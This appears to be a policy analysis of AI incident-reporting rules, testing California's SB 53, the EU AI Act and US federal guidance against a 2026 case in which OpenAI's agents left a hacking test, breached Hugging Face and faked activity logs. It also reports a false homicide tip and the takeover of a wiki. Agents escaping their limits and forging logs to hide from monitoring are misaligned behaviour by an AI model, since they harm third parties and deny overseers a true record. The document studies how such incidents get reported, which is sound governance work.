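The case for pressure rests on how much the companies have left out or found late. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki case until outsiders published it, and the Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report the false tip. CNAS warns that developers' own monitoring may miss dangerous behaviour. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that companies disclose incidents immediately and said it would not tolerate late reports. It did not specify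 any penalties, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

Leniency towards companies that disclose their own failures is sensible, but it gives them little reason to disclose unless concealment is risky. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) thinks the Trajectory Labs case went well because each organisation knew that the other would publish, which made concealment risky. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Neely concedes that two reports are a thin basis for a general rule.

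Most people affected by agents are less able than Epoch AI to notice what happened and publish it. The Philadelphia police, for example, would probably never have known about the false tip if Anthropic had not told them, because a spam filter caught it before any homicide investigator saw it.

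## Legal reporting duties for AI developers, tested on the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. California and the European Union already had laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but it is doubtful that either law required OpenAI to report this one.

### California's three conditions

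California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The law's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires them to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

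The report can be very short. It must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. Large developers that break the law risk civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

Most of the difficulty lies in the definition. As Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain, four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. It has three conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

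1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior".
3. It demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about the first because, when they wrote in July, there was no public evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR provided that evidence in late August, when it found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

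The third condition is the hardest to meet, because stealing the answers to a test is far from killing 50 people. But almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability raises the risk of catastrophe a little, so whether the breach meets the condition depends on how large an increase counts as material.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This was 16 days before METR published its findings about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement identifies the condition the breach failed to meet.

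State officials could judge this case because both companies had made it public. Normally the developer first decides whether an event meets the definition. If it decides the event does not, it files no report and the office has nothing to review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

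The word "discovering" also gives developers some latitude. OpenAI says it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). If the breach had been reportable, the 15 days would have ended on 31 July at the earliest, ten days after OpenAI spoke up voluntarily. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company little reason to follow up early signs, such as the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May.

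New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53. New York requires reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't apply to events that the definition excludes. If all three states record few incidents, that will be only weak evidence that incidents are rare, because the same companies will have applied the same definition.

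### A model that was not on the European market

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some hiring and medical software, must report to national authorities. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 55 is more relevant here because a model taking a hacking test is not obviously a high-risk system under the Act.

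The EU AI Act's duties begin once a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal research model that it never released. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. On that reading, the Act does not cover the period when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

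However, some of the agents ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, its part in the attack could have been reportable.

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Neither document makes clear whether the duty to report covers an unreleased model.

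OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. News reports describe a filing about a different event, the takeover of a German wiki by OpenAI's agents. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received that filing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. OpenAI may have reported both events, or the two accounts may describe a single filing. The Commission did not say when OpenAI filed the wiki report, PYMNTS notes, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before outside researchers exposed the takeover on 4 September.

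A company unsure whether the law's wording covers an event may report it as a precaution, particularly when the event is already public, so a notification does not prove that the duty applied. The different outcomes in California and Europe may therefore reflect OpenAI's caution as much as any difference between the laws.

A breach can also reach a regulator through data protection law. HSF Kramer points out that a breach of personal data is still reportable when no human attacker was involved. The duty to report falls on the organisation responsible for the data. If the agents reached personal data at Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to decide whether to report it, and OpenAI could not keep the event out of the regulator's records by classifying it as minor.

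### Federal guidance and the White House task force

In early September, the White House's framework for advanced AI still had no public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That began to change in October, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying the government and repairing the harm were not optional, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

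At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, then said it was considering making reports mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. Counted from the task force's creation on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027. For now, developers are being told to disclose immediately, but there is no settled definition of what to disclose.

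The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. Its definition of a control incident, based on an agent's "significant uninstructed actions", is much wider than California's. The guidance also covers *control near-misses*, events that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

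The Hugging Face breach fits the first definition well. OpenAI had told the models to hack, as KQED put it, but had not told them to leave the test or break into another company. The definition does not require injury or catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer decide which uninstructed actions are significant.

The agencies also exclude actions directed by an adversary, such as someone who plants hidden instructions on a web page for an agent to find. Separating these actions from those an agent takes on its own is useful for finding causes, but the developer will usually be the first to decide which kind occurred. The managers at Dallas–Fort Worth removed errors from their count by making a similar choice.

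Under the guidance, companies should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

| Rule | Words that decide the case | Result for the Hugging Face breach |
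|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | Probably the same for a similar breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "placed on the market" | Doubtful, though GovAI says OpenAI notified the EU |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | "significant uninstructed actions" | A control incident |
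| White House task force | None published yet | Unclear |

### California's yearly figure from 2027

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The developers' own reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the yearly report may be all that outsiders see.

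The first official figure could be zero or close to it, even though AI agents attacked several organisations that year. If developers read SB 53 as state officials did, they will not have reported the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local writes that the law also did not cover the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the takeover of the German wiki.

A low figure would still be useful evidence about injuries and deaths, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require serious harm, which people outside the company would often notice. A zero would be some evidence that nobody had traced a death or injury of this kind to a frontier model, but very little evidence about whether agents had escaped their limits without hurting anyone.

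The figure could also change for administrative reasons. SB 53 allows the office to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, which may not require it to send reports to California. Suppose five developers each file eight reports in one year, and three of them switch to federal reporting the next. California's count would fall 60%, from 40 to 16, even if the developers' models had not changed.

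The yearly report also covers incidents the office has reviewed, rather than incidents that happened during the year. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A backlog, or a decision to spend less time on public reports, could lower the count. If the Legislature widens the definition, the count will probably jump. Similarly, NHTSA's narrowing of its definition in 2025 would be expected to lower the count of automated vehicle crashes.

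The office could show these effects by publishing how many developers filed reports, how many had switched to federal reporting and how many incidents fell into each of the four categories. It could also publish the quarter in which each incident occurred. However, there are so few large developers that even anonymous details might reveal which company had an incident.

### Widening the definition

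GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations for improving the reporting laws. The table sorts them by the part of the reporting process they would change and also includes a shorter deadline, which advisers to California's governor proposed in November.

| Proposal | What it changes | Effect on the developer's control of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Definition | None, but more reports |
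| Cover training, testing and internal use | Definition | None, but more reports |
| Identify agents more reliably | Detection and recognition | Reduces it, because outsiders can trace an agent |
| Preserve specified data | Recording | Reduces it if outsiders can inspect the data |
| Investigate serious cases independently | Classification and explanation | Reduces it for events that are already known |
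| Protect those who report early | Disclosure | None, but probably more reports |
| Require and check plans to fix failures | Action after a report | None, though it could lower the event rate |
| Shorten the deadline to 48 hours | Reporting delay | Little, because the developer still discovers the event |

The first two proposals would close the gap that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers are likely to use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They would base reporting on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced dangerous abilities or revealed a security failure. A company could apply these tests before it knew whether its model had been deceptive. Under SB 53, it may have to investigate this before it knows whether it must report.

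Wider definitions would bring in many minor reports. Developers could plausibly file 20,000 near misses a year, given that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining tens of thousands of events. If an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff. If each needed a 40-hour investigation, it would take about 470 staff. Officials could therefore sort all the reports but not investigate them all, and a serious case could sit unread among thousands of routine ones.

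Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping reports short and requiring more detail only in serious cases. They would let developers report less urgent events periodically, or send a brief notice first and a full account after containing the problem. They also warn against tying the duty to report to a voluntary risk assessment, since a company could then avoid reporting by skipping the assessment.

A duty to report near misses is better suited to learning how controls fail than to comparing companies, because each developer would still decide how hard to look for near misses and what counts as one.

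### Records and investigators outside the developer's control

Preserving data could reduce a developer's control over the count more than any change in the definition, because outsiders could search the data for events that the company missed or chose not to report. The federal guidance recommends keeping whatever model weights, network logs and records of actions the system blocked an investigation needs. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also recommends keeping time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, and having humans and models from a different family check the key facts. The Hugging Face agents faked logs, which shows why protection against tampering is necessary. Checks by humans and other models would have strengthened Anthropic's search of its old transcripts, which used Claude as the reviewer.

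Such records are expensive to store and can contain customers' private data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the guidance with privacy rules that limit how much data they may keep. A law could reduce the cost by requiring companies to keep full records for only a limited period, but that period would have to be long. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, when a company that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had any from January.

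Hugging Face detected the July intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. With the more reliable attribution that GovAI proposes, websites could tell whose agent had visited them, and more victims could report incidents themselves. But an agent that forges logs or uses stolen credentials may also hide its identity.

Independent investigators are useful only if they can choose what to examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face breach, but Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. They could describe the agents' behaviour in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI should have caught the agents earlier.

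Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep their business, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The governor's advisers recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assigning auditors would most clearly reduce the developer's control, because a strict auditor would no longer risk losing the client. But the state would need to know enough about AI to choose auditors well.

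Even a strong investigator can start only after someone has recognised an event. GovAI's recommendation covers only sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so it would help explain known cases but could not replace a random audit for estimating how many events a company misses.

### Legal exposure and protection for reporters

The case for a safe harbour is that a candid report can harm the company that files it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents. His office also enforces SB 53, which allows it to pass incident reports on to other authorities, so a report filed under that law can reach the office suing OpenAI. The federal Department of Justice has also announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence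 Task Force*.

National Law Review notes that the federal guidance does not address legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. It advises companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate. This is legal and protects the company, but it could leave the regulator with a brief, careful report while the most useful findings stay in the lawyers' files.

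GovAI wants governments to test safe harbour arrangements that reward early, candid reports. Such arrangements could let a negligent developer escape punishment by reporting its own failure. To limit this risk, a law could exclude crimes and deliberate violations, as NASA's reporting system does. It could also grant only use immunity, as Bond proposed for aviation in 1979, so that an agency could still act on evidence from the victim or from logs. The law could still let victims sue, and it could deny protection to a company that reports only after someone else has exposed the event.

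Even so, the protection might lead companies to report every doubtful event to secure immunity. That would raise the count and add to the overload.

Wei and Heim (2025) address this conflict in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* by examining incident reporting in nine US industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare). They write that systems seldom combine learning from incidents with holding companies accountable, because the two purposes call for opposite designs: fines hold companies accountable but discourage reports.

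Their solution is to run separate systems. AI developers and their staff could report voluntarily to a body that only studies incidents, while members of the public could report harms to a regulator with the power to audit. The White House task force seems to want one process to serve both purposes, since Clayton has described the government as a "cop on the beat" and also asked companies for candid dialogue.

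Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from more kinds of people. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its wildlife strike database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources. A similar approach for AI could include contractors, customers, cloud providers and the owners of websites that agents visit. This would reduce the developer's control, because the regulator might still learn of incidents the developer did not report. It would also create duplicates, which agencies would have to match before counting.

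Protecting trade secrets is a reason to keep some reports confidential, as SB 53 already does. But full confidentiality prevents outside researchers from checking those reports, as redaction does with crash reports. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the governor's advisers proposed having licensed auditors give state regulators unredacted findings. This would let someone other than the developer check the classification without revealing trade secrets to competitors.

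### Changes under way in California

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), in which he asked for recommendations and told state agencies to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November and recommends wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline for critical safety incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees.

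OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This request makes a wider definition more likely, though companies and regulators may disagree about how much outside access to allow.

None of the recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The state's separate scheme for certifying independent auditors is also unfinished, with application criteria due by 1 May 2027. California will therefore probably have to publish its first yearly count under the old definition, before those auditors can check what developers left out.
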